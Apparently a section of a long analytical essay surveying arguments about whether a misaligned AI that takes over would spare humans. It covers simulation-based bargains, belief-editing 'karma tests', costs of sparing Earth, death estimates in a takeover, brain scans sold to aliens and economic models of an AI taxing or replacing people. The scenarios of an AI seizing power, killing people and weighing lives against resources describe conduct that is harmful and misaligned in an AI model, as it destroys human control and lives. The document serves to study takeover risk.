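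Soares also objects that humans would be paying the AI with its own property. Suppose humans ask an AI for half the universe, and promise to use some of it to simulate the AI and pay the copies 1% of the universe. The AI would have 51% of the universe if it agreed and all of it if it refused, so it refuses. Matolcsi accepts the calculation, but the payments in his proposal come from worlds where humans kept control, and the AI gives up much less than it is offered.

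### Whether the winners could and would pay

Those worlds have to be common enough. Suppose humans keep control in a share *a* of civilizations like ours, and each successful civilization runs *N* simulations and pays *r* planets in each. An AI that cannot tell these cases apart should put its probability of being simulated at *aN*/(*aN* + 1 − *a*). Giving up one planet is then worthwhile when

*aNr* > 1 − *a*.

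If humans succeed one time in ten, they have to give away more than nine planets in total each time they succeed. If they succeed one time in a thousand, the total has to exceed 999. For an AI that values planets in proportion to their number, only the total *Nr* matters, so ten planets in each of a million simulations have the same effect as ten million planets in one. Soares concluded that the simulations add nothing, and that the proposal is a trade between the worlds where humans win and the worlds where they lose. Matolcsi largely agrees, but wants to run many simulations in case the AI pays more attention to its chance of being in one than a perfect maximizer would.

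Soares thought that *a* might be minute. He argued that a 20% chance of humanity winning expresses our uncertainty, and doesn't mean that humans win in 20% of the branches into which the present divides on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If victory required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the losing branches would outnumber the winning ones by about 4 × 10²² to one, and the winners could hardly buy the losers a single star with everything they had. Matolcsi replied that the count should include civilizations that diverged from ours long ago, since many of them would be just as unsure of success and would think of the same hedge. He added that if the outcome were really so fixed, Soares's own work on AI safety could make almost no difference.

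Soares answered that the winners in more distant branches would have many more lost civilizations to rescue, and could not easily tell which of the civilizations they imagined had really existed. He dropped the second objection after he and Matolcsi tried to settle the terms of a bet. Winners could wait until a real species nearby was about to launch an unaligned AI, and make their offer there. Even if they had to guess which species were real, an AI that could not distinguish their simulations from reality should accept the trade. Soares now grants that the share of aliens who would make such a trade is not vanishingly small. But he thinks it simpler to imagine aliens who buy humans from an AI openly, and he expects such buyers would more likely do something weird with them than something nice.

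A victorious AI could also simulate its own early life and reward the young AI for ignoring humans. If humans had a 1% chance of winning and ran 1,000 simulations whenever they won, the AI would need only about ten per victory to match their expected number. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards rather than the simulations, and that people who want to save the Earth would offer more than an AI with linear values. The AI's simulations would not sway a perfect maximizer in any case, because paying itself in paperclips it would have made anyway adds nothing to the total. They are a bigger problem for the less perfect AIs that Matolcsi hoped to influence by running many simulations.

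Wei Dai doubted that the winners would keep the promise. He argued that a promise made now cannot bind people after they have survived, just as a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books does not bind him as an adult. Matolcsi thought that a rich adult might well keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on them. Dai answered that this fraction would matter much more to future utilitarians, who could turn every extra planet into something they valued. He added that they would see Matolcsi's trade as a loss, since it gives up several planets in one world to save one planet in another. Another reader thought that a young AI, unsure whether the winners would keep the promise, would put the chance at about 50% and still accept the deal, since this would only raise the threshold for *p* from 9% to 17%.

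### Karma tests

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* argues that an AI is probably in a test with an unknown number of levels, so leaving one simulation would not prove that the next world was real. The simulators could never be sure that nobody was testing them either, so even the strongest agent would have the uncertainty that Alexander's argument requires.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes that simulators also alter what the AI believes about logic. Matolcsi's trade fails if an AI can prove that humans almost never win. In a karma test, the simulators edit the AI's thoughts so that a false proof about who ends up in power seems sound, and undo any thought that would expose the deception. In one example, a group of old women believe they have mastered magic and rule their world. Actors take the place of anyone they torture. After a few years, the simulators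 bring the women out and give more resources to those who were merciful, while the cruel ones become ordinary citizens.

An AI that knew of such tests could not fully trust its own proof that humans had nothing to offer. It would not have to think a test likely, because under the proposal it would spend only a billionth of the universe on the weak. If the reward were as large as the universe the AI sees, a probability of just over one in a billion would be enough to justify the spending. But at such low probabilities the AI would also have to consider tests that reward ruthlessness, and the proposal doesn't show that these are any less likely.

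One critic said that humans running the tests to fool an AI would be little evidence that anyone else runs them, since a powerful civilization without an alignment problem would have no reason to. The critic also doubted that people would ever understand a superintelligence well enough to deceive every part of its mind. The proposal's author replied that the tests' subjects could be much less intelligent, that a friendly superintelligence could do the editing, and that any side that feared total defeat in a conflict would have a motive to run them.

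Matolcsi's criticism is harder to answer. He had considered tampering with a simulated AI's estimate of humanity's chances, though he was unsure whether this would be ethical. But an AI that doubts logic itself has little basis for guessing what the simulators want. They might care about humans, or octopuses, or rocks, or agents that do not exist yet. The author answers that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, because there are about 10²² stars and so room for everyone. Matolcsi replied that there might not be enough room if "agent" and "existing" were defined broadly enough. The usual reason to think few beings love cruelty is that evolution would seldom produce such beings, but beings from a world with a different logic need not have evolved.

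He would start with trades between the humans and AIs that win in the branches that have split off since the release of ChatGPT, then gradually include more distant trades. He agrees that trades across different logics are worth trying eventually, but thinks there is a decent chance they would not work at all.

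## What these reasons would secure for humans under a dominant AI

Even a sound reason to cooperate may secure little for the people it protects. The simulators in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* ask an AI to give up one planet, whereas the keyholder bargaining with a boxed AI wants half the universe. A probability high enough to justify giving up a planet may be far too low to justify giving up half the universe. How much humans could get therefore depends on what they ask for and how much the AI would lose by granting it.

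The table shows roughly how much an AI that could otherwise use everything within reach would give up in each case. The figures for Earth and for uploads are from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer from a scan of someone's brain. Storing the scan without running it should take even fewer resources.

| What humans would get | Price, as a share of everything the AI could reach |
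|---|---|
| Half the reachable universe | 50% |
| Survival on an intact Earth | less than a billionth |
| Survival as uploads | about a trillionth, perhaps less |
| One distant star system | between 10⁻²¹ and 10⁻²⁴ |

The AI would give up more by sparing Earth than by sparing a distant star, because it starts here. Its industry would kill people as a by-product, for example by boiling the oceans or taking the planet apart for materials. To avoid this, it would have to expand more slowly. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. On Toby Ord's estimate that each year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach, the AI would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars, from a month's delay.

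### Half the universe

Soares and Greenblatt agree that decision theory gives an AI no reason to hand humans a large share of the universe. Promises an AI makes before it becomes dominant fail mainly because humans cannot tell which AIs would keep them, but asking for a large share has further problems.

Humans could lose such a deal because other AIs can offer better terms. Suppose humans will release a paperclip maximizer only if it promises them half the universe, while a careless laboratory is about to release an AI that wants staples. A reader of Soares's argument noticed that the two AIs could do better without the humans, if they could predict each other. The paperclip maximizer refuses the humans' terms and stays in its box. The other AI gets out, keeps a quarter of the universe for staples and fills the rest with paperclips. The paperclip maximizer gets three quarters of the universe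 instead of half, and humans get nothing.

Half a universe is also hard to specify. Soares points out that the AI would need an exact idea of what humans wanted done with their half, and humans would have to find that idea in its mind and check it. If they got it wrong, they might receive something they didn't want, such as human-shaped piles of paperclips. Survival is easier to specify. Matolcsi, who proposed the simulators' offer, thinks an AI that had learned in training to predict human approval could work out what leaving people alone meant.

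### One star system

Even a promise of one star system, which Soares puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, fails if the AI can become sure enough that its release never depended on whether it would keep the promise. Soares thinks it could, because a whole star would justify using enormous resources to study its makers, including scanning their brains. He estimates that it would need evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, though the figure is closer to 80, since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

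The star's share may be larger than Soares says. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion reachable galaxies. At a hundred billion stars each, that makes 4 × 10²⁰ stars, so the AI would need evidence equal to about 68 coin tosses. A difference of a dozen tosses has little effect on the argument.

The argument is convincing, but it addresses only one reason for giving up the star. The AI would also have to be almost as certain that no alien would ever give it anything in return for looking after humans, that no simulator was watching, and that nothing in its own goals favoured people. It can't settle those questions by examining its makers' brains.

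Greenblatt's reply to Soares relies on these other reasons. He thinks it somewhat likely that a misaligned AI would spend at least a tiny share of its resources, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living people want. By the same count of stars, even a trillionth is 400 million star systems. But he adds that such an AI might kill hundreds of millions of people while taking over, then round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

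Soares agrees that a star would be easier for humans to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier still. He also agrees that an AI with a goal such as protecting its own reward signal might have little use for its last star system. But he still guesses that humans would get nothing.

### Earth and its sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that an AI would need some reason to spare Earth, however little it lost by doing so. Some people expect an AI to leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big, but an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would still lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give people $77 just because they ask.

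Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so it would have been right to guess that he would spare a little for the less fortunate. But he gives to causes he has chosen. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost about $600 billion, more than three times his fortune. A charitable AI would also have to choose among causes, and it might not choose humans.

Yudkowsky grants that an AI that cared about people could keep them alive on much less than Earth's sunlight. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

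Suppose the AI wants as many stars as possible and loses three galaxies for every year it delays its expansion. In a month it would lose about three stars for each living person, so it would wait that long to keep people alive only if it valued each life at more than that. A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 from every star, and thought it would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But this AI values all of humanity at only eight million stars, and it would lose that many in 14 minutes of delay.

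An AI that cares slightly about people therefore won't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. A billionth of the universe is still several galaxies, and an AI that could always use another galaxy would be reluctant to give one up. Greenblatt's argument works better for an AI whose other goals have diminishing returns, because the last few galaxies would add little to those goals.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that AIs will be so easily satisfied. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. An AI that wanted to minimize its own effort might build a hard-working AI to do things for it. And if training produces a goal with a hundred components, one component that always benefits from more energy is enough to make the AI want all the sunlight.

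Paul Christiano starts from the same picture of messy goals but is more hopeful. He argues that the more components an AI's preferences have, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind, and that training puts almost no pressure on an AI to lose such a small amount of kindness. The two views are compatible, because one AI could have both an insatiable component and a kind one. The kind component would then have to outweigh the three stars per person, and it would have to be concern for people as they are. Sceptics think an AI is more likely to care about a distorted version of people, such as crude simulated humans who constantly praise its work.

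Even an AI with a sufficient motive might not act on it. Greenblatt mentions an AI so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it, though he notes that such an AI would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal. Several AIs might be racing to expand, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might neglect to protect people, as human organisations seldom do well at things they care about only slightly.

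### Deaths in a takeover

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all living people would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he explains how he reached these figures. His estimates for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

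| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends mostly on slight motives to keep people alive. He puts the chance that an AI has at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive is not enough at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He then lowers the risk a little because the AI might have a much stronger motive, or might not want to expand quickly.

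The reader who imagined the AI with 1,000 units per star puts the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10–15%. Using 12% instead of 85% lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and works from about 70% to about 10%. Most of the 12% comes from aliens, with about 1% each from training and from humans who kept control in other branches of the universe. The aliens would need to be kind in a very specific way. They would have to mind that humans were gone, and not feel that a trillion other happy beings made up for it.

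Small motives do even less to limit deaths during the takeover. Suppose an AI values sparing humanity at a millionth of what it would gain by winning. It would use a weapon that kills everyone if the weapon raised its chance of winning by more than one in a million. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents would probably find many such weapons worth using, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill people too. In the discussion of Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also said the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths was closer to 50% than 99%.

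An AI that was dominant from the start would have less reason to kill people for its own safety, because they could not threaten it. The danger is greatest while the AI still has something to fear from humans, which is also when humans have the most to bargain with.

### Brain scans for sale

Soares suggests that an AI that killed everyone might first scan their brains, in case it ever met aliens who would pay for the scans in paperclips. Friendly aliens might then revive the people and give them a small region of space to live in. He doesn't regard this as a trade between humans and the AI, because humans would have lost everything and would depend on the aliens' compassion. Yudkowsky has also mentioned the possibility of being "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later".

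A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the AI's reasoning to that of someone who inherits a work of art. Keeping it takes up a little space, but somebody may want to buy it one day. If keeping the scans used a trillionth of the AI's resources, and the chance of finding a buyer was one in a thousand, keeping them would be worthwhile only if the buyer would give more than a billionth of those resources in return. If sparing Earth used a billionth, the buyer would have to give more than a millionth at the same odds.

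This is probably the way to prepare for meeting someone who cares about humans that takes the fewest resources, so an AI moved only by that possibility may well choose it over sparing anyone. A trading partner who cared about people's bodies as well as their minds would have to make the AI expect more in return for living humans.

An AI's reputation for kindness is worth less if some visitors dislike kindness, but its scans of human minds are worth more if cruel buyers also want them, because their payments count as much as anyone else's. The AI could also sell copies of the same scan to both kind and cruel buyers. One reader of Soares's argument worried about what aliens with frightening values might do with human minds, and this could be worse than death for the people scanned.

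People disagree about whether being scanned and uploaded counts as survival. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI uploads them against their will and they would still object after thinking it over. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving everyone physically alive, but only two for saving them as uploads, and only if the uploads had experiences like those of ordinary people.

Soares doubts that agents in other universes would help humans by trading with the AI. The partners imagined in ECL, for instance, could use fewer resources to create happy civilizations in places where an AI already wanted to help, and they might care about many things more than about humans. An alien that the AI actually meets at least could not save these particular people with fewer resources elsewhere.

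### What humans produce

Humans might also be safe because they make things the AI wants, even if there are no aliens and the AI isn't kind. Thompson considers a series of cases in which the human position gets steadily weaker. In the first, a government can punish theft, and the AI pays for its zinc as long as punishing a theft would hurt humans less than tolerating it. He then supposes the AI is too strong for any government to punish.

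#### Rival AIs

Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and humans can move their production from one to another. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and it collects less in later years. It has reason to hold back under the same condition as the patient tax collector, who took 6 units a year rather than seize 10 at once.

Thompson assumes that people lose less under the rival, for example because it has less use for zinc. Identical rivals might offer little protection. Suppose people produce 10 units a year, lose a year's output by moving, and value next year's output at 90% of this year's. If every AI takes 5 units, the local AI can raise its take to 5.5 before people would gain by leaving. The others can then raise theirs to 5.95, and soon all take 6, the amount each would take without competition.

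An AI with rivals could do better by binding itself to a low rate, because people would then move to its territory from everywhere else. That gives it a reason to make a cooperative commitment, but a dominant AI has no rivals and so lacks this reason. The reason also depends on people being able to leave, and an AI that can take their zinc by force can presumably stop them from leaving with it. Rivals could also make things worse if they were racing to expand, as Greenblatt fears.

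#### A monopolist

When humans have nowhere to flee, Thompson relies on the AI's interest in what they will produce later, an argument he takes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. He expects an AI to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if that increased the slaves' output over the long run, and would avoid torture that reduced it. This interest would not protect anyone who could no longer work.

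The argument requires that human output stay worth more to the AI than the land, energy and materials humans use. Let T be the yearly tax, g what the AI could make each year by using those resources itself, and K what it would spend once on replacing people with machines. With a discount factor of δ, the AI does better by keeping the humans when

g − T < (1 − δ)K.

Suppose the tax is 6 and the machines cost 100.

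| Discount factor (δ) | The AI keeps humans if it could make less than |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 a year |
| 0.9 | 16 a year |
| 0.99 | 7 a year |
| 0.999 | 6.1 a year |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee, and the AI is impatient. But patience no longer protects people once machines can make better use of what people live on. At a discount factor of 0.5, the AI is only just patient enough to tax people rather than seize everything, and it has little interest in a large investment that pays off slowly, such as replacing them. A more patient AI would still tax people rather than seize everything, but it is much more willing to replace them.

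#### Comparative advantage

Thompson expects human work to keep its value because of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc, but its advantage could be even greater in designing tiny machines or travelling between stars. It would then gain by leaving the mining to people.

Yudkowsky accepts the economics and illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

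| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, yet both countries save time if Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will stay in Sylvania. Freedonia saves one hour by trading with them. If it could save two by driving them out and using their land, it would be better off doing that, even though the theorem about trade would still be true.

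Yudkowsky points out that this happened to horses. Once people had cars, a horse's work was not always worth its hay, and owners sent many horses to the glue factory. He also notes that Europeans didn't necessarily gain more from Native Americans' labour than from their land.

Comparative advantage also puts no lower limit on wages. Suppose that in an hour the AI could either do engineering worth 1,000 units or mine 100 kilograms of zinc. It will pay people up to 10 units a kilogram for zinc. If it builds a simple machine that mines zinc for 1 unit a kilogram, it will pay no more than 1. Someone who mines a kilogram an hour, but uses food, land and energy worth 2 units to the AI in that time, is then a net loss to it. Yudkowsky compares working for a superintelligence to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault might think the biscuit is worth that much, but he can buy one for less elsewhere.

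Human work would probably keep some value after a takeover until the AI had its own mines and factories. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies during such a transition. Thompson's arguments fit this period best, which could be short.

#### Trade on credit

Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take from humans and no interest in what happens to them later. He adapts Peter Leeson's account of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People who expect robbers can avoid stockpiling anything worth stealing. The AI cannot take zinc that nobody has produced, so it has to pay in advance if it wants any.

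Suppose the AI gets 10 by stealing a large stock, 6 by trading, 3 by ignoring humans, and 1 by stealing the little they need to live on. If humans produce a large stock, the AI steals it. If they produce only what they need, the AI can ignore them or pay now for zinc delivered later. Waiting reduces the value of the trade, so the AI pays in advance only if later zinc is worth at least half as much to it as zinc now. Humans then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had.

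This gives even a party with no means of resistance some bargaining power, provided it can refuse to work. An AI that could force people to mine zinc would not need to pay them. The model also ends when they deliver the zinc, but a dominant AI could then take back any part of the payment they had not yet used up.

The AI also has to prefer ignoring poor people to robbing them. Thompson thinks this is realistic, because robbing people who have almost nothing would take energy and attention that the AI could put to better use. But people who stop mining still live on top of the ore. If taking their land is worth 7 to the AI, it gains more that way than by trading with them or leaving them alone.
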